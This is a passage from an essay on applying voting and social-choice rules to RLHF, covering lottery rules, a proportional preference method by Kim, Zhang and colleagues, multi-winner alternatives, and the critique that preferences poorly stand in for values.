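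The lottery has drawbacks too. Exact copies of an answer don't affect it, but near-copies can. An answer's probability can also fall when someone ranks it higher. If one of the four people who rank the options A, C, B moved C to the top, C's probability would fall from 9 to 8 per cent, because C's larger lead over A helps B. When there are only two answers, a 51 per cent majority always wins, as it does under the Borda rule.

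Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to this last feature. They want each answer to appear at least in some proportion to the share of people who like it best. A random dictatorship would do this perfectly, but it requires knowing people's favourites, which comparisons don't always reveal. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although A is now nobody's favourite.

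Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares are possible. The number of people whose favourite is a given answer can't exceed the number who prefer it to any single rival. In the colour example, this gives upper limits of 60 per cent for blue, 40 for red and zero for green. Because these add up to 100, they must be the true shares. In the 23-voter example, the limits are 8 people for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, and the true numbers are 8, 9 and 6. The method keeps the model's answers close to the possible shares. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, in line with the group's size. Developers don't need to know which annotator belongs to which group.

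The researchers report that the method worked on both recommendation data and a language model. A setting moves the result from proportionality towards the answer that wins every head-to-head contest, so a developer who wants more of one must accept less of the other. The proportional guarantee depends only on first choices. If half the annotators love one answer, half love its opposite and everyone finds a third acceptable, the method doesn't guarantee the third any share.

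These laboratory results show how the rules treat a given set of preferences. They support the theorists' claim that the choice of rule affects the trained model. They are weaker evidence that users would be better served, because each user sees one answer, not the distribution. A user who gets the minority's answer to a disputed question may not know that others got a different one, whereas residents can see when their city funds a minority's project.

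Conitzer and colleagues mention an alternative closer to proportional budgeting. A rule that elects several winners could choose a few answers that together represent the annotators, and the model could present them all in one reply. This would suit a question about abortion better than a lottery, since every user would see the range of views. It would not suit a request for a poem, or any decision an AI system has to make itself.

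### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think a better voting rule would only make a model better at pursuing the wrong goal. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. A choice between two answers doesn't show the reasons for it, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. The four think an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, as a doctor or a judge should, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

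The Pittsburgh evidence gives this criticism some support, since the shelter director there chose his own written rule over a model, even though the model predicted his choices better. Comparisons also reflect what people like. An annotator may prefer a flattering answer to an honest one while believing chatbots should be honest.

Defenders of social choice can reply that a group negotiating standards still needs a procedure for combining opinions, because people disagree about what a good assistant should do. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about constitutions. Besides preferences, social choice theory covers judgements about whether a statement is true or a rule is right, and Polis participants were already voting on principles for a chatbot when they wrote the public constitution.

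The reply is convincing about the need for a procedure, but it also implies that RLHF is a poor one. If the task is to agree on standards, people need to see the proposed standards, hear reasons and know how their votes will count. A citizens' assembly offers all of that, while a stream of paid comparisons between two answers offers almost none of it. The critics' position therefore makes the civic systems more relevant to writing a model's rules and less relevant to fitting its reward model.
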